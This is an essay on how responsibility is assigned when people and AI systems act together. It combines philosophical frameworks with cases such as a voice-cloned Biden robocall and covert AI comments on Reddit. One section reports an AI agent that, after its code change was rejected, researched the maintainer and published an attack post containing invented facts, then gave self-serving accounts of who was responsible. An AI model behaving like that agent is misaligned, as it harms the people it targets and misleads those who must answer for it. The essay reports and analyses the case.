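# Attributing responsibility for the actions of human–AI hybrid agents

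## What is a human–AI hybrid agent, and what does responsibility for its actions mean?

A human–AI hybrid agent is a person and an AI system whose contributions combine in a single action, text or public persona, so that neither contribution alone explains the result. Using the term does not settle whether the pair is itself an agent. A journalist who drafts an article with a chatbot is part of such a pair, as is an engineer who gives an AI system a programming task and ships the result.

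AI systems make it harder to apply the methods philosophers and lawyers have long used to decide who must answer for a harm. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) identifies two features that distinguish these systems from ordinary tools. Nobody fully specifies how they should reach a goal, which makes their outputs harder to predict, and people increasingly delegate decisions to them. Several parties also contribute to each result. The developer built the model or the software, the deployer is an organisation that puts it to use under its own authority, and the operator is the person who sets it up or instructs it. Ethicists call the difficulty of identifying a responsible individual among so many contributors the problem of many hands.

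### One letter, written four ways

Suppose a removal firm breaks a table belonging to Nora, who operates an AI system. The firm receives a letter of complaint containing one false claim, that the driver had been drinking, and suspends the driver. A letter like this could come about in at least four ways.

Nora might dictate the letter and have the AI system polish it. She says the driver "seemed out of it", the system changes this to "appeared to be intoxicated", and she sends the letter without noticing.

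Or Nora might delegate the complaint to an AI agent, which is software that pursues a goal over several steps using tools. She tells it only to get compensation for the table. The agent looks up the firm, finds an old online review about a drunken driver, builds the complaint around that review and sends the letter from Nora's account.

The idea for the proposed letter comes from an AI assistant. Nora has given it access to her mail, where it finds the removal invoice and a message to her sister about the table. It suggests a complaint and writes the text. Nora, who had not thought of complaining, copies the text out and posts it.

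The persona letter is written in the name of Ruth Calder, a fictional consumer campaigner. Nora and the AI system have written as Ruth for months. Nora wrote some of the letters, the AI system wrote others, and most contain writing from both. The letters now express firm opinions about removal companies, and Nora cannot remember choosing those opinions.

| Letter | Who chose the goal | Who chose the means | Who could stop it |
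|---|---|---|---|
| Polished | Nora | Nora, apart from some wording | Nora, until she sent it |
| Delegated | Nora | The AI agent | Nora, before giving the instruction; afterwards only if she was watching or the software asked for approval |
| Proposed | The AI system suggested it and Nora adopted it | The AI system, for the text; Nora posted it | Nora, at every step |
| Persona | Nora at first, later hard to tell | Both, in changing proportions | Nora, by closing the account; a single letter only if she read it first |

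The deployer could also shut the whole service down, but it never sees this particular letter.

Delegation is the arrangement closest to how people run AI agents at present. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, observe that humans still specify most of the end goals, as a passenger gives a driverless taxi its destination, while the system forms the sub-goals and plans. That is already enough to disturb the usual way of tracing an act to a person. With a simple tool the chain from command to action stays direct, as *Operational Agency* (2026) puts the contrast, whereas a system that interprets a broad goal and devises its own strategy obscures the link between what the human intended and what happened. The proposed letter has the opposite shape. Nora did not originate the goal, yet she had more chances to stop the letter than she had after delegating it. (Ordinary blame is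 sensitive to who picks the means, too: in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), when one party asked only for money and the other chose to hack banks, participants blamed the hacker more, human or AI.)

Nobody could fill in the table from the letter alone. *When No One Owns the Judgment* (Ye, 2026) argues that a person may write every sentence while the system supplies the angle, and that a system may write most of the text while carrying out a plan the person already had. In peer review, for example, a reviewer who uses AI to improve the wording of an independent assessment can still defend it, but a reviewer who submits a model's objections without being able to evaluate them cannot. Ye calls the second result an "unowned judgment", a claim or decision that enters consequential work with no one ready to answer for it. The polished letter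 carries this risk because the software's change looked like a matter of style but added an accusation.

### Three uses of "agent"

In computing, an agent is a piece of software like the one in the delegated letter. In law, an agent is a person who acts for another person, the principal, and owes duties under agency law. A solicitor Nora hired to write her complaint would be her legal agent, but the AI agent is not, because no legal system treats AI systems as legal persons, according to Porter and colleagues.

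Philosophers use the word "agent" more broadly, for anything that can act, and many of them think agency comes in degrees. Chai and Railton list seven capacities that a system may have more or less of: it represents its surroundings, directs itself at goals, assigns expected values to its possible actions, selects among them, plans and monitors itself, learns when its expectations fail, and does all this without outside control. A robotic vacuum cleaner scores low on these capacities, but its profile still differs from that of a grain of sand carried by a current.

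Nyholm (2017), in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, instead describes increasingly demanding levels of agency. At the lowest level is a robot that looks for objects of a certain shape and puts them in a bucket. At the next level, an agent follows rules in pursuing its goals, and at the level above that, it does so under an authority who can stop it. What Nyholm calls responsible agency also requires the agent to understand criticism of its conduct and respond by defending or changing that conduct. A chatbot will readily defend the sentence about the driver, but a fluent defence does not establish whether it understands the criticism.

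Much confusion comes from switching between these uses. "The agent sent the letter" may be a plain fact about software, but we can't infer from it whether the software is a legal agent or can fairly be blamed. The phrase "hybrid agent" draws on the philosophical use. *Cognitive Integration for Hybrid Collective Agency* (2025) defends the strong reading, that some human–machine pairs really are collective agents, but we can call Nora and her software a hybrid agent without accepting that.

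### Senses of "responsible"

The question "Who is responsible for the sentence about the driver?" combines at least five different questions. Porter and colleagues separate most of them with a scheme that goes back to the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart.

Causal responsibility requires the least. On one test, something is a cause if it is a necessary element of a set of conditions that together suffice for the outcome. In the case of the delegated letter, Nora's instruction, the AI agent's choice of sentence, the old review and the firm's readiness to believe a complaint all pass this test. Storms and software can also be causes in this sense. Moral responsibility requires more than causing an outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* gives the case of someone who flips a switch and causes an explosion that they had no reason to expect, and it may still be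 wrong to blame them.

Answerability means being the person others can rightly ask for reasons. The driver may ask Nora why her letter accuses him, and it would be strange for her to reply that the question has nothing to do with her. Accountability means being open to blame, to sanction or to a duty to repair the damage. Porter and colleagues, who call answerability "attributability", hold that a person is accountable only if she is answerable and also fell short of a moral duty or of the care and respect that people owe each other. So Nora could be answerable and still escape blame if her reasons are good. The philosopher Gary Watson separated the two because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, holding someone accountable involves demands and unwelcome treatment, and this raises issues of fairness that tracing an act to its source does not.

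Legal liability has its own rules. Criminal liability generally requires both the prohibited conduct and a guilty state of mind. Negligence, which many civil claims in common-law countries rely on, requires a duty of care, a breach of it, harm that the breach caused, and harm of a kind that the duty covers. A false accusation may also fall under defamation, which has different conditions. Legal liability and moral blame can also differ. An employer may have to pay for an employee's wrong without being at fault itself, which lawyers call vicarious liability, and a person may deserve blame for something that no court would hold them liable for.

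All of these concern something that has already happened. A forward-looking duty concerns what someone ought to do beforehand, such as reading a letter before it goes out. People often mean this when they say somebody "has a responsibility". Porter and colleagues say such a duty should be clear, suited to the context, achievable in practice and free of conflict with the person's other duties. They give the example of a driver expected to take over an automated car in an instant, which no driver can do. If Nora's software sent four hundred letters a day, a duty to read each one closely would also be impossible to fulfil.

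### Control and knowledge

Most accounts hold that a person is to blame for an outcome only if they caused it, had control over the act, and knew or could have foreseen what it would bring about. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* treats the last condition as a requirement on the person's cognitive state, separate from whether they acted freely.

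Philosophers have long disagreed about what control requires. On one view, the person must have been able to do otherwise. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza instead require that the act come from the person's own psychological process and that this process respond to reasons. On either view, Nora controlled the posting of the proposed letter. With the delegated letter, she controlled only the instruction. The process that put the drinking into the complaint was not hers, and she had no say in it at the time.

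Knowledge is even harder to assess, because the answer depends on how specifically we describe what Nora needed to know. She did not know that this letter would accuse this driver of drinking, but she may well have known that AI systems sometimes assert things without good grounds. She is excused if blame requires foreseeing the particular sentence, but probably not if foreseeing the general kind of mistake is enough.

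Some philosophers reject the usual conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy groups T. M. Scanlon, Angela Smith and others as attributionists, who hold that a person can be blameworthy for conduct that reflects their own evaluative judgments. Several attributionists do not require control. Attributionists could blame Nora for the delegated letter if her inattention showed how little she cared about the people her complaint might hurt.

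### The responsibility gap

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines would cause harms for which nobody meets these conditions. He starts from the ordinary rule that the operator is responsible as long as a machine behaves as the manufacturer specified, and the manufacturer is responsible when it does not. This rule is based on control, which the manufacturer transfers to the operator by stating in the manual what the machine will do. If someone burns down their house with an ordinary candle, they are responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is.

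Matthias describes a vehicle on Mars that a technician steers from Earth. During a sandstorm, with signals taking twenty minutes to arrive, it falls into a hole. Nobody is at fault, and society absorbs the loss as it does with other accidents. Matthias then changes the case so that the vehicle steers itself and learns from the terrain it crosses. It falls into a hole again, but this time the technician gave no command that led there. The programmer can reply that the algorithm was sound and that the vehicle based its decision on experience it gathered on Mars, which was not in the original program. The same difficulty in assigning responsibility arises on Earth when a learning lift strands an executive on the 34th floor, or when a robot pet teaches itself to gallop and runs into a child.

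Matthias argues that just blame requires control, and that controlling a machine requires being able to predict what it will do. Machines that learn change their own rules while they operate, and nobody can read off what a neural network knows, even after training has ended; people can only test it and observe what it does. Neither the manufacturer nor the operator can therefore predict the particular behaviour, so he concludes that blaming either for it would be unjust. Matthias thinks that giving up such machines is not realistic, which leaves a growing class of harms that we cannot assign to anyone under the traditional rules. He mostly treats moral and legal responsibility together.

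The delegated letter fits this pattern closely, because Nora did not foresee the sentence and the developer had never heard of the driver. If the argument is sound, the driver has been wronged, but it would be unjust to blame anyone for it. Many philosophers reject the argument.

### Who speaks when Ruth Calder writes?

Even if somebody does meet the conditions for blame for the persona letter, the driver still does not know whom to ask. To analyze such cases, we can use the three roles that the sociologist Erving Goffman (1981) distinguished in *Forms of Talk* within what people loosely call "the speaker". The animator is the voice or sounding box that produces the words. The author selects the sentiments and the wording. The principal is the person whose position the words establish, "someone who is committed to what the words say". *Participation* (2004) illustrates the split with a press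 secretary who delivers a statement that a speech writer composed for a head of state. Goffman's principal resembles the principal of agency law but is a role in speech, which a person can occupy without having appointed anyone.

O'Driscoll and McGreal (2026), in *Determining Accountability in AI-Assisted Scholarship*, apply the scheme to writing with AI. They allow several parties to share each role, and they rename the author the "designer" because in everyday speech "author" also suggests the person who stands behind the claims. In their model of a scholarly paper, the human and the AI system share the designer role, while the named human remains the principal. They admit that this is a simplification, since people often find out what they want to say by writing it. This matters for AI-assisted work because a phrase the AI suggests can become the writer's opinion.

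In Ruth Calder's letter, the mail software animates the words, and Nora and the AI system compose them together. The signature presents Ruth as the principal, but Ruth does not exist. Nora is the obvious candidate, because she created Ruth and kept her going, but she may never have believed that the driver drank, or even read that claim. The firm sees none of this. Goffman remarks that people naturally assume that whoever speaks has also composed the words and means them. In most of his counterexamples, such as reading out a deposition, the audience can tell that this assumption is wrong, but Ruth's readers cannot.

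The months of correspondence make things worse because they give Ruth a history that people come to rely on. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, call an entity "addressable" when others can identify it, communicate with it and make it bear the consequences of its obligations. Ruth has an email address and answers promptly, but the driver cannot make her bear any consequences. He would need the interaction log, a time-stamped record of instructions, outputs and approvals. The log could show who wrote the sentence about drinking, but not whether Nora had ever made the accusation her own. Ye points out that tracing where a judgment came from does not settle this.

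## Who answered for it when people and AI systems misled others together?

The driver accused in Ruth Calder's letter could not tell whom to ask about it. In five real cases between 2024 and 2026, those misled by people and AI systems acting together faced a similar problem. In some cases, nobody could find the person behind the deception. In others, that person was known, but the penalty fell mostly on somebody else or had little effect.

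### An AI agent attacks a software maintainer

In February 2026 an AI agent named MJ Rathbun submitted a code change to matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected it. The project requires a human to take part in every contribution, and this task was meant for beginners to learn from. The agent then researched Shambaugh and attacked him by name in a post of about 1,100 words on its own blog. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh estimates that a quarter of the comments he saw online took the agent's side, usually where people had followed a link straight to its blog.

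The operator eventually came forward anonymously. They had set the agent up with OpenClaw, new software for running AI agents, on a separate virtual machine with its own accounts. They had switched between models from several providers, so no single company could see everything the agent did. They described the project as a social experiment to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software.

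The agent's main task was to find bugs in science-related projects, fix them and submit the fixes. The operator also told it to schedule its own reminders, reply to comments and blog often, so that they could read the blog instead of getting messages. After that, most of their replies ran to five or ten words. When the agent mentioned a comment on its work, they usually answered with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denies ordering the attack or reading it before it appeared. When the agent reported the angry reaction, they wrote only "you should act more professional". (One clause of the denial literally reads "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", presumably because a "not" dropped out.)

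OpenClaw keeps an agent's personality in a text file called SOUL.md, which the operator and the agent can both edit. The operator's published file, which Shambaugh reproduces, opens by calling the agent a "scientific programming God". It instructs the agent to have strong opinions, stand its ground when it is right and champion free speech. It bans being an asshole and leaking private information, and says everything else is "fair game". The file does not call for attacking anyone, and it contains none of the elaborate trick wording that people use to get around a model's safety training. The operator did not know when the lines about free speech and standing firm were added, so they may not have known whether a person or the software wrote them.

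Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote and published the attack without being told to, a 20% chance that the operator ordered or approved it, and a 5% chance that a person was pretending to be an AI.

Much of the evidence for the first explanation comes from the agent's public record on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Shambaugh found that the account was active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, and that the attack appeared eight hours in. Posts of about a thousand words appeared faster than a person could have researched and typed them. They contained invented facts and had the mannerisms of machine-written prose, while the operator's own statement rambled and had spelling mistakes. The posts and the statement also used different apostrophe characters. The agent later published an apology and attacked nobody else, which a troll would be unlikely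 to do.

Even if the agent acted alone, the operator's share of the blame depends on who wrote the combative file. If the operator wrote it largely as published and then stopped paying attention, that was fairly ordinary negligence. But the agent may have gradually rewritten the file and given itself a personality nobody had chosen, which would be much closer to the learning machines Matthias had in mind. The misspelled lines ("Your a scientific programming God!") look like a person's work, and others read like a model's. Shambaugh thinks the truth is somewhere between these two possibilities.

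The case for a directed attack rests mostly on how little anyone can check. The operator is anonymous, offered only a half-hearted apology, and could have made up both the story and the file. They could also have messaged the agent at any point during the 59 hours. Somebody created a cryptocurrency named after the agent within two hours of the story going viral, which would give a motive, though Shambaugh suspects unrelated opportunists were behind it. The activity record, which does not depend on the operator's word, makes it very likely that software was doing the posting, but it does not show whether somebody sent that software a one-line order in the eighth hour.

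Shambaugh considers whether a person was posing as an AI. He notes that nobody had seen an AI agent make this kind of attack before, and he cites an early Tsinghua University study of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents where MJ Rathbun had spent some time. The study estimated that people masquerading as agents accounted for 54% of the activity there, so an account's claim to be an AI is poor evidence that nobody is directing it. But Shambaugh points out that the 54% might include people who instructed a real agent as well as people who wrote the posts by hand. If most of them were instructing agents, the study gives reason to suspect that MJ Rathbun's operator ordered the attack, but little reason to doubt that the agent existed.

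The agent's own comments did not help establish who was responsible. In one, it argued that the operator was not responsible because the instruction to stop arguing with maintainers came only after the attack. It added that a boss who objects afterwards bears less responsibility than one who urges restraint beforehand, which seems backwards. The agent also wrote that it had deployed itself and given itself the instruction. Shambaugh advises against putting much weight on any of this.

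The operator faced no known penalty. They left the agent running for six days after the attack and never explained why. Shambaugh asked them to shut it down, and its GitHub account became inactive. He had found some clues to the operator's location but did not publish them, to avoid starting a witch hunt.

Within days of the first falsehood about Shambaugh, the technology news site Ars Technica published another. Its article about the attack attributed quotations to him that an AI tool had made up. The site withdrew the article and admitted what had happened, and its reporter apologised and took responsibility. Shambaugh considers this an example of accountability working, because the more than 1,300 people who commented on the site's statement knew whom to be unhappy with. In both cases software produced false statements about him and, if the operator's account is true, a person published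 them or let them appear without checking. The outcomes differed because the reporter had a known name and employer.

### Researchers pose as Reddit users

Members of a research team at the University of Zurich reviewed every comment before it went out, so they could not claim, as MJ Rathbun's operator could, that they had not read what was posted.

Between November 2024 and March 2025, the team ran accounts on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with millions of members where people post an opinion and invite others to argue them out of it. Language models wrote the comments, more than 1,700 in all. In some, the models posed as people, including a rape survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man who opposed the Black Lives Matter movement. In one part of the experiment, a second model guessed a user's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their posting history so that the reply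 could be tailored to them. In their instructions, the researchers falsely told this model that the users had given informed consent.

The forum's rules prohibited undisclosed AI comments. The researchers told the moderators about the experiment only after collecting the data, and the moderators informed the members in April 2025. The researchers said they had written none of the comments themselves but had manually checked each one to make sure it was not harmful. They apologised for breaking the rules but said the subject was important enough to justify it.

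This case is useful for thinking about hybrid agents because the researchers reviewed the comments before they were posted. In principle, this gave them about as much control as Nora had over the letter she copied out and posted, since they could have stopped any of the comments. But they were checking for harm as they understood it, and the false identities were part of the design. A reviewer who shares the aim of the deception will approve a comment written in the voice of a fictional rape survivor. The review did not protect the people on the forum, but it did mean that the researchers could not blame the software for the comments.

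Reddit banned the accounts. Its chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment morally and legally wrong and said the company was preparing formal legal demands. Before the study, a faculty ethics commission at the university had called the plan exceptionally challenging and given the team non-binding advice to inform participants as far as possible and follow the platform's rules. When the moderators complained, the university formally warned the principal investigator. At first it did not want to prevent publication, arguing that the insights were important and the risks minimal. After wide criticism, the researchers decided not to publish, and the university announced a stricter review process.

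Because the researchers remained anonymous to the public, the university could discipline them but the people they had deceived could not. Outsiders also could not tell which team member had approved which comment.

### A president's voice on the telephone

On the evening of 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of likely Democratic voters received a recorded call in a voice that sounded like President Joe Biden's. The message urged them to save their vote for November, falsely implying that voting in the primary would stop them from voting in the general election.

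More is known about who did what here than in any of the other cases, because the US telecoms regulator, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), could demand emails and payment records. According to the FCC's *Forfeiture Order* (2024), the political consultant Steve Kramer wrote the script himself and put in "malarkey", a favourite word of Biden's. He emailed it to an acquaintance at 8:57 on a Saturday morning. The acquaintance ran it through ElevenLabs' voice-cloning software and sent back two versions by 10:13, for $150.

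Kramer then chose the telephone number that recipients would see, which belonged to a prominent New Hampshire Democrat who was running a write-in campaign for Biden. He gave the recording, the number, a list of voters and a calling schedule to the company Voice Broadcasting, which placed 9,581 calls using the equipment of a related company, Life Corporation. A carrier, Lingo Telecom, put some of the calls onto the telephone network.

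The AI only imitated a voice. It did not choose the goal, the words or the voters. In Goffman's terms, Kramer was the author, the software was part of the sounding box, and the call presented Biden as the principal. The Democrat whose number Kramer had used had to leave a dinner to deal with confused callers and spent the next day correcting the story.

Kramer told his acquaintance Paul Carpenter, a New Orleans street magician, that nobody could trace the calls because the number was false, but investigators traced them from one company to the next. Carpenter also told his story to NBC News, and three days later Kramer publicly took responsibility. He told Ramer (2024), in *The voice in a robocall sounded like Biden*, that he had wanted to warn people about the dangers of AI and that the companies had not known what he was doing. The FCC rejected this account of his motives and found that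 he had intended to defraud voters and cause harm.

#### The consultant

Three bodies then considered what Kramer had done, and they reached different results. The FCC fined him $6 million in September 2024, charging $1,000 for each of 3,000 calls it had verified and doubling the total because the conduct was so serious. The fine was for the false caller ID, so Kramer would have broken the same rule with a human impressionist, although the FCC said that a cloned voice may be further evidence of intent to defraud.

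New Hampshire prosecuted Kramer on 11 felony counts of voter suppression, each carrying up to seven years in prison, and 11 lesser counts of impersonating a candidate. His lawyers argued that the robocall message never gave Biden's name and that Biden was not a declared candidate in the primary (Nashua Telegraph, *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden*, 2025). Kramer called the primary a meaningless straw poll because the national party had not sanctioned its date. In June 2025 the jury acquitted him on every count, although he had admitted to creating the calls (NHPR, *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty*, 2025).

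The League of Women Voters, a civic organisation, and three voters had meanwhile sued Kramer in federal court. He never appeared, and in October 2025 a magistrate judge recommended finding him liable on all four counts (U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire, *Report and Recommendation*, 2025). The acquittal did not bar the civil claims, because they arose under different statutes and needed proof only on the balance of probabilities. Kramer could be liable even though other people had dialled the numbers, since the law on automated calls can hold a person liable for what others do on their behalf. All three voters had recognised the call as a fake and voted anyway. The court still treated them as victims of an unlawful attempt to intimidate or coerce them, so the claim did not require the deception to have worked.

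The district judge issued the latest ruling in the case, a default judgment, on 21 November 2025. The court ordered Kramer to pay each of the three voters $7,500 and barred him from repeating the conduct anywhere in the country. Because Kramer had not contested the plaintiffs' factual allegations, the court took them as true, which makes the judgment a weaker precedent than the League's description of it as "critical" suggests. Kramer told the Associated Press, in a story carried by Insurance Journal (2025), that he would not pay the voters, and he has also refused to pay the FCC. The federal fine was still unpaid and its enforcement unresolved, according to a February 2026 update to Werner's *Individual Charged with Voter Suppression Over AI-Generated President Biden Robocalls* (2024).

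#### The magician and the carrier

Carpenter, who made the recording, said of his part, "I created the gun. I didn't shoot it." He said he had believed that Kramer worked for Biden, and Kramer confirmed that Carpenter had not known how the recording would be used. ElevenLabs suspended the account of the recording's creator, according to a person familiar with the matter cited in Fortune's *AI firm ElevenLabs bans account for Biden audio deepfake* (2024). The FCC's order refers to Carpenter as "Individual-1" and treats him as a source of evidence. The League did not sue him.

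Lingo Telecom was further from the deception than anyone else, but it agreed to pay the largest sum. US carriers attach a digital rating to calls showing how far they trust the caller ID. The FCC alleged that Lingo gave these calls the highest rating without trying to check the number, and proposed a $2 million fine. Lingo settled for $1 million in August 2024 and, under the FCC's *Order* (2024), accepted a compliance plan. The League of Women Voters later dropped Lingo from the lawsuit. According to the League, Voice Broadcasting and Life Corporation also settled with the plaintiffs and agreed to take steps against similar calls.

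In October 2026, the FCC was considering a conservative group's request to relax its restrictions on political robocalls, including those with AI-generated voices (Scripps News, *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms*, 2026).

### False journalists and an honest research staff

Kramer worked with people who could be questioned and companies that kept records. On 8 October 2026, OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, exposed two influence campaigns in *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*. The operators were in Russia and Iran, and OpenAI did not name any of them.

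The Russian campaign aimed mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America, and partly to influence politics in countries such as Argentina and Bolivia. Its operators set up a Social Research Center that claimed to study the Indian diaspora in the region. They appear to have controlled it through a fictional woman named Mia Clark, whom Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) describes. The center employed real people in Latin America, who did their research in good faith and seem to have had no idea that they were working for a Russian operation.

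The local staff seem to have written much of the center's published material themselves, according to Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*. The operators used ChatGPT mostly for office work, especially reports to their unnamed superiors. They also used it to produce fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings, some of which circulated online.

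Most worries about hybrid agents assume the opposite arrangement. Here, people did the honest writing and lent credibility to an organisation whose purpose they did not know. The staff authored their reports in Goffman's sense, and presumably meant what they wrote, but they were wrong about whom they were writing for. If blame requires knowledge, they are not to blame for the campaign. Yet they are the people a local newspaper or prosecutor could most easily find.

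The operators deceived many others. *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network* (Lautman, 2026) recounts how they impersonated government officials and tricked schools into holding events that the operators could use for anti-Ukrainian propaganda. Some of the false claims spread so far that fact-checkers and officials denied them.

The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and used them to pitch articles about the conflict between the United States and Iran. OpenAI found nearly 100 articles under these names in about a dozen publications, the earliest from July 2025. The operators used ChatGPT to improve long articles and prepare the pitches. They also used it to write batches of social media comments, which hardly anyone seems to have noticed. The articles probably drew more attention. One of the outlets had almost two million followers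 on Facebook, and NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) notes that stories placed in established media appeared to reach more people than campaigns built on fake accounts. The editors who accepted the articles apparently treated each byline as a person, much as the removal firm treated Ruth Calder.

OpenAI rated the campaigns 4 and 5 on a six-point severity scale, according to Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks*. It banned the accounts and passed information to the authorities. Evidence linked the Russian campaign to an organisation called Politology or La Compania, which reportedly succeeded the influence network of the late oligarch Yevgeny Prigozhin, but OpenAI did not attribute the campaign to a specific group. Nor did it identify who was behind the Iranian campaign.

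Outsiders know the AI's part only because the operators did so much of their work in ChatGPT, including drafting their internal reports, and OpenAI could read their requests. MJ Rathbun's operator had spread the agent's work over several providers, so no single company had a comparable view. OpenAI saw what the operators typed into ChatGPT but had to piece together the rest. Some of the claims of success come from reports that the operators wrote to impress their superiors, though OpenAI checked these claims against what it could find online.

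### The philosopher who did not exist

Andrea Colamedici, an Italian philosopher and publisher, invented Jianwei Xun, a supposed philosopher from Hong Kong who lived in Berlin. Xun's book *Hypnocracy*, which credited Colamedici as its translator, came out in Italy around the turn of 2025. It argued that power now works by shaping what people perceive, through a flood of competing stories that keeps them in something like a trance. Journalists and academics in several countries took it up. The Italian magazine *L'Espresso* revealed in April 2025 that Xun did not exist.

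Colamedici said that he had developed the book in dialogue with two AI systems, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's ChatGPT. By his account, he used them to generate and criticise ideas rather than simply asking for a book. He regarded the book as a philosophical experiment that subjected its readers to the kind of manipulation it described.

The harm is harder to state than in the other cases because nobody lost a vote or was defamed. Readers believed Xun was a real thinker with a life and a point of view, and reporters passed this belief on to their own readers. The Spanish newspaper *El País* withdrew an article about Xun. Colamedici had to explain himself in public, but the exposure also brought the book a great deal of attention and suited its argument.

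It is unclear how much of *Hypnocracy* came from the AI systems, because the public account of the collaboration is Colamedici's own. Having presented the book as a joint work with AI, he had reason to describe the AI's part as large enough to be interesting and his own as large enough to deserve credit. MJ Rathbun's operator, by contrast, had good reason to make the human part look small. Both accounts may be true, but outsiders would need the interaction logs to check them.

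### Who had control, and who could be reached

| Case | Who had most control | Who was within reach | Known consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| MJ Rathbun | The operator | Nobody, while the operator stayed anonymous | None for the operator; the agent's account went quiet |
| Reddit experiment | The research team | The principal investigator, through the university | A formal warning; the study went unpublished |
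| Biden robocall | Kramer | Kramer, Carpenter and three companies | A fine and damages that Kramer refuses to pay; a $1 million settlement by the carrier; a suspended account |
| Influence campaigns | The operators in Russia and Iran | The local staff and the outlets | Banned accounts |
| *Hypnocracy* | Colamedici | Colamedici | Public criticism and a withdrawn article |

The people with the most control could sometimes be reached, and Kramer and Colamedici both gave interviews, but it mattered more whether anyone had leverage over them. The University of Zurich could discipline its own researcher. Lingo had a strong reason to settle because the FCC regulates its industry and had threatened to let other carriers block its calls. Kramer could ignore both a regulator and a federal court, at least for now. As a result, the largest sum anyone has agreed to pay for the robocall comes from Lingo,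 which knew nothing of the plan. That is not necessarily unfair, since Lingo had vouched for a number without checking it, but the payment is for that failure and not for the deception.

ElevenLabs and OpenAI, the companies behind the AI models, imposed penalties in these cases but received none. Closing an account is quick and doesn't require a court, but it compensates nobody. A determined operator can also open another account or move to a different model.

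The outcomes also depended strikingly little on the AI's share of the work. The software supplied only a voice in New Hampshire and wrote every comment on Reddit, yet in both cases people had clearly planned the deception and could have stopped it. They met the usual conditions of control and knowledge, so there was no responsibility gap of the kind Matthias describes. There was no such gap in the influence campaigns either, although nobody has publicly identified the operators. Most of these cases raise only the problem of finding the guilty person, not of establishing that there is one.

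MJ Rathbun is the only serious candidate for a responsibility gap. If the agent drifted into its combative personality and attacked Shambaugh unprompted, the operator did not choose the attack and may not have foreseen anything like it. Even then, they had told an agent with its own blog to answer strangers without asking first, so some sort of offence was easy to predict. The excuse also covers only the short time before the agent reported the complaints. After that, the operator knew about the post and could have taken it down, but they told the agent to be more professional and let it run.

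## Do a person and an AI system act together, or does the person use an instrument?

The operator of the AI agent MJ Rathbun treated it much as a manager treats a junior colleague, giving it work, leaving the details to it and telling it off when people complained. If the comparison is accurate, the operator and the agent acted together, and we should judge the operator by the rules for joint action. If it is only a figure of speech, the operator used software, and we should apply the rules for using risky things.

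Nyholm argues that people act together with automated cars and military robots. Köhler (2020), in *Instrumental Robots*, replies that the person uses an instrument, even if that instrument is a limited kind of agent. They agree on who is to blame in ordinary cases but disagree about why.

### Nyholm's argument from supervision

Nyholm was responding to philosophers who saw responsibility gaps in automated weapons and cars. Robert Sparrow, for example, had argued, much as Matthias did, that neither the programmers nor the commanders of an autonomous weapon could fairly be held responsible for the deaths it causes, and that punishing the weapon would be pointless.

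Nyholm thinks this argument assumes that the weapon acts on its own. Unpredictability alone does not excuse anyone, because a person who knowingly uses a dangerous device that works at random is responsible for the harm it does. There could be a responsibility gap only if the machine were an independent agent whose decisions came between the person and the harm. Nyholm argues in three steps that today's machines are not such agents.

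1. Automated systems have supervised agency. A self-driving car pursues a goal, uses a representation of its surroundings and keeps to the traffic rules, while somebody watches over it and can stop it or take over.
2. Supervised agency is collaborative when the supervisor sets the goal. A child who plays with its toys while its parents watch is acting on its own. If a parent tells the child to rake leaves and checks that it rakes them properly, the two are gardening together, even though the child does most of the work. The car resembles the child with the rake, since it never chose to go to the grocery store.
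3. Responsibility for a collaboration falls on the party who initiates, supervises and manages it, if only that party is capable of being responsible.

He supports the third step with a case that Köhler calls Adult/Child. An adult and a child rob a bank on the adult's initiative. The child holds the gun and does most of the work, but the adult would give orders if necessary. Clearly, we should blame the adult.

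Nyholm then applies the same reasoning to cars. In Driver, a person supervises a car on autopilot while riding in it and would take over if needed, so that person is responsible. In Company, the manufacturer monitors the car and keeps updating it until it drives the way the company wants, so the people at the manufacturer are mainly responsible. The two cases follow real crashes from 2016. After a fatal collision, Tesla insisted that the customer was always in control and responsible, whereas Google accepted some responsibility when its test car hit a bus.

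Many cars fit both descriptions. The owner decides where to go and the company determines how the car gets there, so the car collaborates with each of them, although they hardly collaborate with each other. Nyholm suggests asking who supervises the car, who can stop it, whose preferences it follows, who is best placed to monitor it and who broadly understands how it works. Ownership and professional roles matter too. The answers may well point to different people, and Nyholm does not try to settle who is more responsible. He also accepts that a real responsibility gap could arise if people completely lost control of a machine, or if a military robot appeared on a battlefield from nowhere.

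### What it takes to act together

The argument depends mostly on its second step, and that step depends on what "together" means. Two strangers who happen to walk side by side are not going for a walk together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency* retells another example, from John Searle, in which people scattered around a park all run to the same shelter when it starts to rain. A dance troupe could make exactly the same movements as part of a performance, but only the dancers would be doing something together. Most philosophers who write about this think that the dancers have a shared intention and the people escaping the rain do not, but they disagree about what a shared intention is.

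#### Bratman: plans that fit together

Michael Bratman builds shared intentions out of the ordinary intentions of individuals. In the version that Köhler uses, two people share an intention to go to New York if they meet three conditions:

1. Each intends that they go to New York.
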